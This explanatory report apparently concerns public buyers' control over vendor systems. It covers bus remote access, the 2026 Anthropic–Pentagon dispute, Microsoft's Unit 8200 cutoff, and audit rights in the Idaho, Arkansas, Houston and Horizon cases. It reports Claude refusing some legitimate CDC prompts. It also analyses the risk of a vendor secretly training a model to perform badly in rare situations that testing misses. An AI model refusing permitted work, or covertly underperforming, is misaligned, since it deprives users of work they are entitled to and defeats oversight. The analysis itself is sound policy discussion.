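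NHO Transport's *Bruk av kinesiske busser* (2025), a letter from the bus operators' association, objects that Ruter compared a new Chinese bus with an older Dutch one, and argues that a new European bus would have had many of the same components. This is a fair criticism of any conclusion specific to Chinese buses. It also makes the finding about remote access more important, because the problem may apply to most new buses.

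The association also repeated a claim that removing the SIM card would cut the connection. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026), in *ITS Norway mener*, reply that the tests never demonstrated this. They say the project, which Tjomsland worked on, had only suggested isolating the communications module that contains the card. Signals can also reach a bus through Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, satellite or a hidden electronic SIM. The project planned to test the idea in the fall of 2026.

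Other countries also checked their buses. According to RSIS (2026), Denmark had 262 Yutong buses, and British officials agreed that disabling such buses remotely was technically possible. In a May 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the British transport secretary nevertheless said the risk was under control because updates to the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England had to take place in a workshop (Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026). This procedure protects well against careless updates, but less well against a manufacturer or hacker who ignores it.

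Since July 1, 2026, Norway's procurement law has stated explicitly that public buyers may set security and preparedness requirements at every stage of a purchase and should consider doing so where relevant. Buyers already had this power, but the counties that buy bus services had made little use of it, according to a consultation paper from the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet), *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026).

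In that paper, published on August 19, the ministry also proposed advising counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, and to spread orders among manufacturers. It would let counties depart from the zero-emission rule for city buses when security required it. The consultation ran until November 19.

The ministry's main argument is about concentration. It expects buses from countries without such cooperation to make up about 60% of the national fleet by 2033 if nothing changes. The ministry considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would directly launch a cyberattack on vehicles made in their own country, but a single manufacturer could affect a large part of the fleet if it stopped supplying parts or updates. Ruter had 305 Chinese-made buses out of 1,401, and Oslo had another 76 on order, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp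 krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*.

Changing an order can be expensive. The bus operator Unibuss replaced planned buses from the Chinese maker CRRC with Polish ones after Ruter raised concerns about human rights and national security. The supplier, Yes-EU, is claiming up to 585 million kroner, and the case was due in court in October, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Leverandør krever halv milliard av Unibuss etter omstridt bussbytte*. Ruter denies having asked Unibuss to switch. A buyer that puts its security requirements in the tender is much less likely to face a claim like this.

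### When only the vendor has the switch

A contractual right to stop a system is a promise by the vendor to stop it on request. If the vendor refuses, the city can ask a court for an order or sue for damages, but the program will keep closing 200 cases a day in the meantime. Even a willing vendor may be unable to act because it has gone bankrupt, hackers have locked it out, or the only engineer who knows the system cannot be reached.

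The promise protects the city even less against a stop it doesn't want. A contract could forbid a bus maker to disable a bus remotely, but if the buses stopped during an evacuation, damages paid years later would come too late to help. Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the manufacturer controls and encrypts the update process, so an operator may not be able to see what an update will change.

A city therefore needs its own technical means of stopping the system. Marlow might have its program send each night's closures in a file to a payment system that the city runs. An official could then stop the closures without the vendor's help by refusing to load the file. The city would lose this option if the vendor's software paid claimants directly, so it has to settle the design before it signs the contract.

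Ruter's power to delay signals works in a similar way, but an operator that holds back an update may also hold back a security fix. It needs staff who can tell which updates contain security fixes, or at least test an update on one bus before releasing it to the rest.

Marlow should also test its own switch. Once a year, on an ordinary workday, the benefits director could hold back the closure file and have caseworkers handle that day's cases by hand. This would show how many cases they can process and whether the deputy knows the password.

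## Limits a vendor places on government use

A vendor can also stop a government from using a working system in a particular way. If Marlow's council lets the police use the rent-assistance scores, the vendor can act on an objection in three ways.

| What the vendor does | What happens when the police ask | What the city can do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids the use in the contract | The police can open the scores, but the city breaches the contract | Renegotiate, or risk a lawsuit or cancellation |
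| Refuses to supply the service | The vendor won't give the police access, or stops serving the city | Buy or build a replacement |
| Builds the refusal into the product | The program rejects the request | Wait for the vendor to change the program |

A contractual use restriction works only if the vendor learns about a breach. A vendor that hosts the software might notice police logging in when the contract bars them, but one whose software runs on the customer's own machines might never find out. A refusal built into the software takes effect whether or not the vendor knows about the attempted use.

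Developers commonly train language models to decline some requests, but these refusals can also block legitimate work. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

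The difference between a promise and a built-in refusal became important in 2026, when Anthropic and the US military disputed restrictions two sentences long.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

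Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was already looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software could pick a target and fire without a person's approval. While these limits were in force, the department gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

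That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two exceptions by arguing that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also offered to help the department move to another vendor.

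Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" but said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. Otherwise he would designate the company a *supply chain risk*, a label that shuts a supplier out of military purchases, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since using the act would imply that the department needs a product it also considers too dangerous to buy.

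Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

The formal determination is dated March 3, four days after the announcement, and Anthropic received it on March 4. That morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei and had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

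### Two laws and two rulings

The department relied on two laws, which define a supply chain risk in similar but not identical words. A challenge to each had to go to a different court, and Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
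| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Final ruling | August 27, 2026, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | September 25, 2026, for the department, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin first examined whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable the model or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, which the government did not rebut. A delivered model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the department tests each replacement before using it. Anthropic can't see the department's prompts or shut the model down. The government backed away from the claim and conceded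 that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

The department's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin found that this distrust came mainly from the company's public criticism. The memo described Anthropic as behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had acted without first giving Anthropic a chance to respond, and had violated § 3252. She wrote that the department could choose another vendor but could not impose these penalties.

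The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the § 4713 exclusion while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*).

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's exclusion of Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped the model from doing government work more than once. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would perform as needed. It found that the department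 had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterward.

The two courts described the overseas operation quite differently. In Lin's account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to another software vendor, and the record did not show whether the comment concerned ethics, law or Claude's abilities. Before the government acted, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the use. On those facts, little uncertainty seems to remain.

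The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Hegseth's offer to drop the threat if Anthropic signed supports that reading. But the refusal does not explain why he also forbade contractors to buy Claude for unrelated work. The refusal may have triggered the exclusion, and anger at Anthropic's public statements may have made the penalties broader. If so, each court identified part of the motive, and the narrower § 4713 exclusion was bound to be easier to defend than the announcements of February 27.

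### What counts as manipulation

The statutory rulings can coexist because the laws are worded differently. One law refers to "an adversary" who might "subvert" a system, which is an odd fit for an American company negotiating a contract. The other refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a system. The company is certainly "any person", but it is harder to say whether it might "manipulate" a system.

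Anthropic argued that § 4713 targets hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must have some ill intent to be a supply chain risk. The majority disagreed, saying that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." It read "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

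Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the same list of verbs alongside the law's history and concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means." She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department considers unreasonable. Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, states that she thought Anthropic did meet the definition, which is the reverse of her argument and probably the result of a dropped "not".

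The text gives some support to both sides. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one of the listed acts, which suggests that the others don't require malice. It also wrote "any person" in 2018, although the older law said "an adversary". On the other hand, a general phrase at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the items before it, and a company does not commit "sabotage" by openly publishing its terms.

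The majority's definition is also too broad. Every software company skillfully designs its product to control how it works. If that is manipulation, nearly every vendor meets the definition, and only the law's other conditions limit its reach. The department head must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Judges who defer heavily on national security are unlikely to examine either finding closely.

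Anthropic made a similar complaint on October 13 in its petition for the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. The full court had not ruled on the petition by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panels in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

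### Should the law be the only limit?

The case for "any lawful use" is that voters choose the officials who direct the military, and Congress and the courts limit what those officials may do. If a use is lawful, the public's representatives have permitted it, and an unelected company that forbids it is replacing their judgment with its own.

The inference from "lawful" to "permitted by the public's representatives" is doubtful, since some things are lawful only because no legislature has ever considered them. Suppose the law lets an agency buy location records from data brokers. If analysts read the records themselves, they can follow perhaps a few hundred people. A language model might let the agency follow millions without any change in the law. Anthropic based its surveillance exception on this kind of gap in the law.

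The best answer to the argument from outdated law is that updating the law is Congress's job. A company's terms are a poor substitute because the public has no vote on them and the company can change its mind. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. These shortcomings are a good reason for Congress to act, but a weaker reason to remove the limit before it does. "Any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The agency's own lawyers usually will, and a secret program may never come before a judge.

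One can defend the weapons exception without settling any of this. Ladder makers print a weight limit on their ladders because they know when the ladders break, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for limiting Claude's use. The department could reply that it runs its own tests and knows its missions better than a software company does, which is a serious reply if the tests are good. But the developer may know about failures that a customer's tests would miss, and the people a faulty weapon kills have no say in how much risk the customer accepts.

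Companies can also usually choose what they sell. A translation firm can turn down interrogation work, and the government can hire a different firm. This freedom is easiest to defend when there are alternatives. If only one company could supply a working model, its refusal would effectively set national policy, and the case for compelling it to supply the model would be much stronger. By Hegseth's own account, there were many other vendors in February 2026. The government has the same freedom and can stop buying from Anthropic because it dislikes two clauses.

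The most worrying possibility for a public body is that a supplier becomes too embedded to drop. The department gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and any operation that depended on it during that time would have had to work within Anthropic's terms. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If that's accurate, a commander could have to wait for a private company to answer a call.

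But the phone call would have decided only whether the department was complying with its contract. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The company could object afterward or decline to renew, but it could not stop an operation. A cautious commander might still treat the contract as a veto.

A vendor could exercise a real veto by training its views into the next version of the model. The government eventually warned that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance". Testing before delivery should catch a model that openly refuses orders but might miss one that performs badly only in rare situations. An "any lawful use" clause offers little protection, because a vendor willing to sabotage its product in secret would presumably also sign the clause. The department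 would need good tests and a second supplier whichever wording the contract used.

### "Any lawful Government purpose"

The General Services Administration proposed similar language for the rest of the federal government. Its March 2026 draft of an AI contract clause included a license to use the vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause went through another round in June before the agency settled on a final text. The March wording is therefore better evidence of what the government wanted at the height of its dispute with Anthropic than of what vendors must now sign.

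A license in those words would address only the first row of the table at the start of this section. If the vendor's online terms forbade a use and the license ranked above them, the agency could go ahead without breaching the contract. But the license only gives permission, so a model trained to decline a request would still decline it unless another part of the contract required the vendor to supply a version that complied. The license by itself also would not keep a vendor from leaving when the contract ended.

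The wording could also permit more than a buyer intends. If Marlow copied it, the city's police could use the rent-assistance scores for any lawful purpose. The council would have removed the vendor's restriction without adding its own.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

A company that hosts a service can enforce its terms by switching the service off, which Anthropic could not do. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On September 25, after an internal review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the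 Israeli military.

The case weakens the argument that elected governments should decide every lawful use, because most of the people on those recordings could not hold the unit accountable by voting in Israeli elections. A supplier's terms may have been one of the few limits on the unit from outside the Israeli state.

The case also shows how little a supplier may know about its customers. Microsoft said its review relied on its own business records and did not look at the unit's data, out of respect for customer privacy. The company acted only after journalists published their findings. The withdrawal had a limited effect on the archive. The Guardian reported that the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data center within days of the first story, weeks before the company cut off the services.

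An ordinary city might not be able to replace a vendor quickly. Marlow's benefits office could probably copy its claim records in a weekend, but it would have no program to score them. If a vendor may withdraw over a forbidden use, the city needs enough notice to find a replacement. Before signing, the city also needs to know which uses the contract forbids and which requests the program will refuse, and the vendor should not be able to add to either list by editing its website.

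The city and the vendor will sometimes disagree about whether a restriction covers a particular use. The contract could let the city's interpretation apply until an arbitrator rules, except where a mistake would do irreversible harm. Giving residents' scores to the police might well do such harm, because officers would still know the scores after a ruling against the city.

If Marlow's council wants to keep the scores away from the police permanently, it should pass an ordinance, because a vendor can waive its own restriction whenever a customer offers enough money.

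## Audit access and trade secrets

An ordinance that bars police from seeing Marlow's rent-assistance scores works only if someone can check whether officers have opened them. The vendor's log would show this, but the city may have no right to read it. The city needs an *audit right*, a contractual right to inspect records, code, data or performance, or to have someone else inspect them. Transparency clauses, which include audit rights, made up only 5.3% of the provisions that Kim and Kesari counted for the Federation of American Scientists.

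Two contracts can both promise an audit and give the city very different things to look at.

| What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as manuals and test reports | The rules the program is supposed to follow | Whether it follows them |
| Decision logs | What happened in each case, and who opened the file | The reason for a result |
| Test access to the running system | How a result changes when one fact changes | Rules that none of the tests trigger |
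| Training and outcome data | Bad records, missing groups, predictions that proved wrong | Mistakes in the code |
| Source code or model weights | The exact steps of a program that people wrote | Faults in the data, and often the reasons behind a learned model's results |

Who gets access also matters. A city auditor can search thousands of decisions for patterns. A woman whose payment is frozen needs only her own file, but she needs it before her deadline to appeal, and a confidential report to Marlow's auditor would not help her at her hearing. A judge may be satisfied with reading code under seal, while reporters and residents can see only what is public.

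### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for an institution. A contractor's assessor fills in a form about each person's needs, and the state's software turns the answers into a yearly budget. In 2011 the state cut some budgets by as much as 42%, according to the complaint described in Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret?* When people asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it said the method was a trade secret.

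Companies keep trade secrets so that competitors cannot copy them. That reason did not apply to Idaho, which had no competitors and had built the tool itself, according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an article republished by IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan.

The formula stayed secret only briefly after participants sued. In March 2012, both sides agreed to a *Preliminary Injunction* from the US District Court for the District of Idaho that let any participant copy the unredacted spreadsheets, including old versions. Members of the public could get the budget tool through a records request.

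The formula turned out to be simple. It began with a fixed amount and added or subtracted money for each answer on the form. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation.

An outsider with test access could work out a formula like this without seeing it. Suppose it has 20 questions with four possible answers each, and the program only adds up a dollar amount for each answer. A tester enters one ordinary case, then changes one answer at a time and records how the budget changes. After 1 + 20 × 3 = 61 cases, the tester knows every dollar amount. Test access to such a program can therefore reveal as much as its source code, so a vendor with a simple formula has a reason to restrict testing too. If the effect of one answer depends on another, the tester needs many more cases.

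But the formula alone would not have shown what was wrong with Idaho's budgets. The worst faults were in the data behind it, according to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state had started with 3,512 participant records and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, and one record listed a budget of $24 million. In the end the statistical software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original set. (The judge put the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300.)

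The state argued that the 733 remaining records were still enough to be statistically significant. That would be a good answer if the missing records resembled the remaining ones, but they did not entirely. One region had far fewer usable records than expected for its size, probably because it had changed how it kept its database.

State officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. Before the state abolished human review of the tool's figures, 62% of reviewed budgets went up. People with the strongest complaints were probably the most likely to get a review, so 62% is not an error rate for the whole program. Nobody knows the true rate, because the state had never checked how many people got inadequate budgets. A program manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

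In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable it violated participants' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. He also awarded their lawyers $400,234 for four years of work and refused to deduct the hours they had spent investigating the tool. Few people whose budgets are cut could pay for such an investigation in advance.

### A manual the vendor would not share

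The company secrets at issue in Idaho concerned the assessment, not the formula. Assessors scored each person with a booklet published by Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, and a few points could change a person's budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the state produce the booklet for appeals. Participants therefore could not prove that an assessor had added up the scores wrongly.

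The publisher warned of lost sales and people learning which answers would raise their scores. The judge thought a protective order, which limits who may see a document and what they may do with it, would address most of the harm. He also pointed out that participants usually needed only the scoring pages.

In a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to replace the budget tool. It chose SIS-A, an assessment made by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). The participants' lawyers later asked that people whose budgets fell be allowed to see the user's manual, which sets out what assessors should consider when they score each item. AAIDD refused to allow this "under any circumstances", although it sold the manual on its website. AAIDD had a policy on who was qualified to buy the manual, but the site did not require buyers to certify their qualifications.

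Idaho was in a weak position because it had no contract with AAIDD. The state had hired Liberty Healthcare to carry out the assessments, and Liberty had licensed SIS-A. In April 2023 AAIDD told Liberty that it would not renew the license. In August a magistrate judge of the US District Court for the District of Idaho declined to bar disclosure of the manual. She wrote in the *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) that the assessment would otherwise remain "a black box". She suggested that if the parties could not agree on limited disclosure, independent assessors who had the manual could help people challenge their scores and testify for them.

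AAIDD stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to look for a tool again. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) held the state in contempt for delaying the new system without asking the court, not for choosing SIS-A. A working group that included the participants' lawyers had compared three tools, and apparently nobody had asked whether the manual could be made public. By then the replacement was almost three years past its court-ordered deadline. The ACLU of Idaho represents the participants, and its page *K.W. v. Armstrong* still reports no fair new system.

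The failure has since affected the people who provide the care, too. Idaho's legislature raised their pay rates in 2022 and reversed part of the increase in 2026. According to News From The States, some lawmakers argued that the raise had been meant partly for the new budget tool, which never arrived. The state might have avoided much of this by asking AAIDD one question before it settled on SIS-A.

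### When nobody can explain the algorithm

In Arkansas, the problem was instead that officials did not understand the algorithm they were using. The state pays attendants to help older and disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person got. From January 2016, nurses asked more than 280 questions, and software used the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours. A state review that May found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours, according to *ARChoices*, a fact sheet by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state.

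Researchers designed the method for grouping people, an outside vendor turned it into software, and the state chose the hours for each group. Senior officials testified that they could not explain the algorithm and did not know of anyone at the agency who could. The state also admitted that it had lost the data on which it based the hours, so even an auditor with complete access to the software could not have checked how the state chose them.

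At a federal trial, it emerged that the state's software and the founder of the grouping method had reached different results for the same person. Someone who can work out the correct result independently can run this kind of test with only one person's answers and without the source code. The test doesn't show how many other people the discrepancy affected.

The trial concerned Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. The judge ruled that the state could not reduce her benefits until it adequately explained why, as Davis reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. Jacobs died 11 days later. The state won on her other constitutional claim, that it lacked ascertainable standards, according to the *Judgment* of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas.

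Other recipients sued in state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 a county judge ruled that the state had given the public inadequate notice of the new system, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services. In January 2019 the state introduced a different assessment, in which nurses from the company Optum asked the questions, according to *Elder v. Putnam*. The rulings addressed what the state had told people and did not establish whether the algorithm allocated care well.

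Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who develops assessment systems of this kind, thinks it is a mistake to demand simplicity. "My washing machine isn't simple," he said in the article that IHPI republished. He argues that a more detailed formula can allocate limited care more fairly than nurses can, and studies support him. He also recommends phasing in changes and letting people adjust the results, advice he says Arkansas ignored.

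The comparison with a washing machine overlooks that its owner can see whether the clothes are clean, while a disabled man told he will get 32 hours of help a week has no similar way to tell whether 32 is the right number. He needs to know which answers put him in his group and which would have put him in the next one, but he doesn't need to understand all 16 pages of the algorithm.

### Houston's teacher scores

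Houston's school district bought teacher scores from the software company SAS but could not check them, because SAS kept its code secret from both the district and the teachers. SAS used students' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to the students' progress, and a teacher could lose their job over a poor score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district conceded that it did not verify teachers' scores or hire anyone else to do so, and that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. An expert working for the teachers could not reproduce them either, despite having much greater access to the code than any teacher had. Reading the code is much less useful for checking scores than running it on the same data.

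Correcting a mistake was difficult too, because the scores depended on one another. The district had told teachers that changing one person's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be costly and could change everyone else's scores.

The federal judge rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, but let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He did not think SAS had to reveal anything, but he thought a public employer that could not give teachers a fair procedure while the algorithm stayed secret would have to stop using it for those decisions. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to fire teachers over scores they could not verify.

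This approach protects the vendor's secret at the buyer's expense. SAS could keep selling its scores elsewhere, but Houston could no longer use the scores it had paid for as planned. A district that learns of this risk during a tender can still ask for better access or choose another supplier.

### Audit records at a price

A contract can also give a public body access to the right records but require it to pay extra if it requests them too often. The UK Post Office prosecuted people who ran local branches when Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, showed that money was missing. Errors in Horizon could show shortfalls that did not exist. Fujitsu held a detailed audit record of what each branch had entered, and the Post Office had to request extracts. According to evidence given to the public inquiry into the scandal, the contract covered a set number of requests a year, and Fujitsu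 charged for more.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. In many of those cases, there was no sign that the Post Office had obtained the audit data before prosecuting. Cost was one reason, but the Post Office also insisted for years that its Horizon software was reliable. Charging for audit data gives an organization that already trusts its software another reason not to check it.

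The Post Office paid for each request, but the accused stood to gain from it. Suppose Marlow's contract had a similar clause that included 50 extracts from the decision log each year and charged $400 for each extra one. If 600 people appealed, getting everyone's records would cost the city $220,000, so somebody in the benefits office would have to choose which appeals deserved evidence. The charge would also have little to do with the vendor's costs if the program could export the records automatically. Giving the city a nightly copy of the whole log would remove the need to choose.

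### What vendors disclose when asked

The least intrusive form of audit is a questionnaire. The GovAI Coalition, a network of American state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in a fact sheet with 23 open-ended questions and makes many of the answers public. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined all 39 fact sheets submitted by October 2025. Two researchers scored each answer from 1 to 3 for how much it disclosed and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

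Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 earned the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and seven got the highest. Some described their data in phrases that could fit almost any product, such as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet".

The answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one of the 39 vendors reported no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor that gave a number reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". That figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know what the vendor tested and which mistakes made up the other 10%.

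The vendors' explanations were often reasonable. They expected competitors to use public records laws to obtain anything they wrote, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge." Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know how that company had trained it. Marlow's vendor cannot hand over records it has never had. An audit right that binds only the vendor may therefore not extend to the company that trained the model, much as Idaho's influence did not extend beyond Liberty Healthcare.

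The 39 vendors chose to take part, so they may have been more forthcoming than the average vendor. But they knew that competitors might read their answers, and they might have told a single customer more in private. The researchers also worked closely with the coalition, though their findings about its form are unflattering. They recommend using the fact sheet to start a conversation with a vendor, not to certify quality. Some agency staff already used vague answers to decide what to ask next.

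### Correcting a model from outside

A public body that can see the results of a vendor's software but cannot change the software can still try to correct the results afterward. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on software that predicts which college students will finish their programs. Colleges use such predictions to decide which students an advisor should contact.

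The researchers had 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the college's real system, so they trained a replica of the same general type and treated it as if a vendor had locked it. They applied six published methods for making predictions fairer and measured the results on 42,138 records they had held back.

Two of the methods widened a gap they were supposed to narrow. The replica predicted success for more international students than domestic ones, partly because international students had finished at higher rates in the past. As the researchers had set them up, both methods treated the smaller group as disadvantaged, so they gave international students a further boost.

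| Correction | International students predicted to succeed | Domestic students predicted to succeed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 75.6% | 16 |
| Relabeling uncertain cases | 92.1% | 71.3% | 21 |
| Changing predictions that seemed biased | 95.6% | 75.6% | 20 |

When the researchers instead favored the group with fewer predicted successes, the first method narrowed the gap to about 9 points. It also hid more struggling domestic students from advisors, while the second method made no difference.

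A third method nearly equalized the share of successful men and women whom the program correctly expected to succeed, which would look good on a dashboard, but it did so by predicting success for almost everyone. Among students who went on to struggle, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men, so advisors would have contacted few of them. The researchers call this "fairness theatre" because the measure improves while the students' situation gets worse.

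A fourth method made the groups' predictions nearly equal by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisors, each advisor would have to contact 100 students in the first weeks of term.

McConvey and colleagues blame much of this on contracts that deny colleges access to the model, but they did not test whether a college with full access would have done better. Some of the trade-offs are mathematically unavoidable when groups succeed at different rates. A college could find most of these failures by comparing predictions with outcomes for each group in records it already has, though it would need the vendor to correct the model's features or training. Outcome data should therefore rank high among Marlow's audit demands, because the city can use it to detect problems even when only the vendor can fix them.

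### How much secrecy do vendors need?

Vendors have an interest in preventing copying, because a small company may have spent years on a method that a larger rival could reproduce in weeks. But vendors also claim secrecy for far more than their methods. According to The Spokesman-Review, the dental insurer MCNA originally redacted all or part of 507 of the 709 pages in its bid for an Idaho contract and the attachments, while a competitor redacted only a few. MCNA argued that disclosure would help competitors in future bids and discourage companies from doing business in the state. The judge was not persuaded, and noted that true trade secrets would still be protected.

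A sealed review protects well against copying because the vendor shows its code only to an auditor or a court-appointed expert who may not pass it on. But the affected person has to trust the expert, who may fail anyway, as the one in Houston did. The reviewer should be able to run the program on real cases and tell the person in plain language what went wrong in their case, without describing the rest of the code.

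The objection that applicants will game disclosed rules is stronger in some programs than in others. If Marlow's fraud score depends on wages that employers report, an applicant who learns the rule cannot change the wages. If it depends on an unchecked answer, such as how many people live in the home, a dishonest applicant who learns the rule will know what to write. The city could disclose the first rule and keep the second confidential, or verify the answer and disclose both.

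AAIDD's position was weaker than this suggests. Participants already received the standards for each rating during the interview, and they wanted the manual only after a budget cut. Idaho assesses people every year, so someone who saw the manual after one assessment could use it to prepare for the next, but giving it only to independent assessors would have reduced that risk.

In Spain, electricity companies use a government program called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for a discount on their bills. Civio, a foundation that investigates public institutions, found that BOSCO was turning down people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and the risk of attacks on the system, and lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to give Civio access to the code.

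The state held the rights to BOSCO, so disclosure did not threaten a private supplier's business, whereas in Houston it would. The court also doubted that hiding code makes it safe, because outside readers can find weaknesses that need fixing. That is a good argument for publishing the code of a program that applies eligibility rules, provided that someone fixes the weaknesses. It does not apply to passwords or claimants' records, which an agency can remove before publication.

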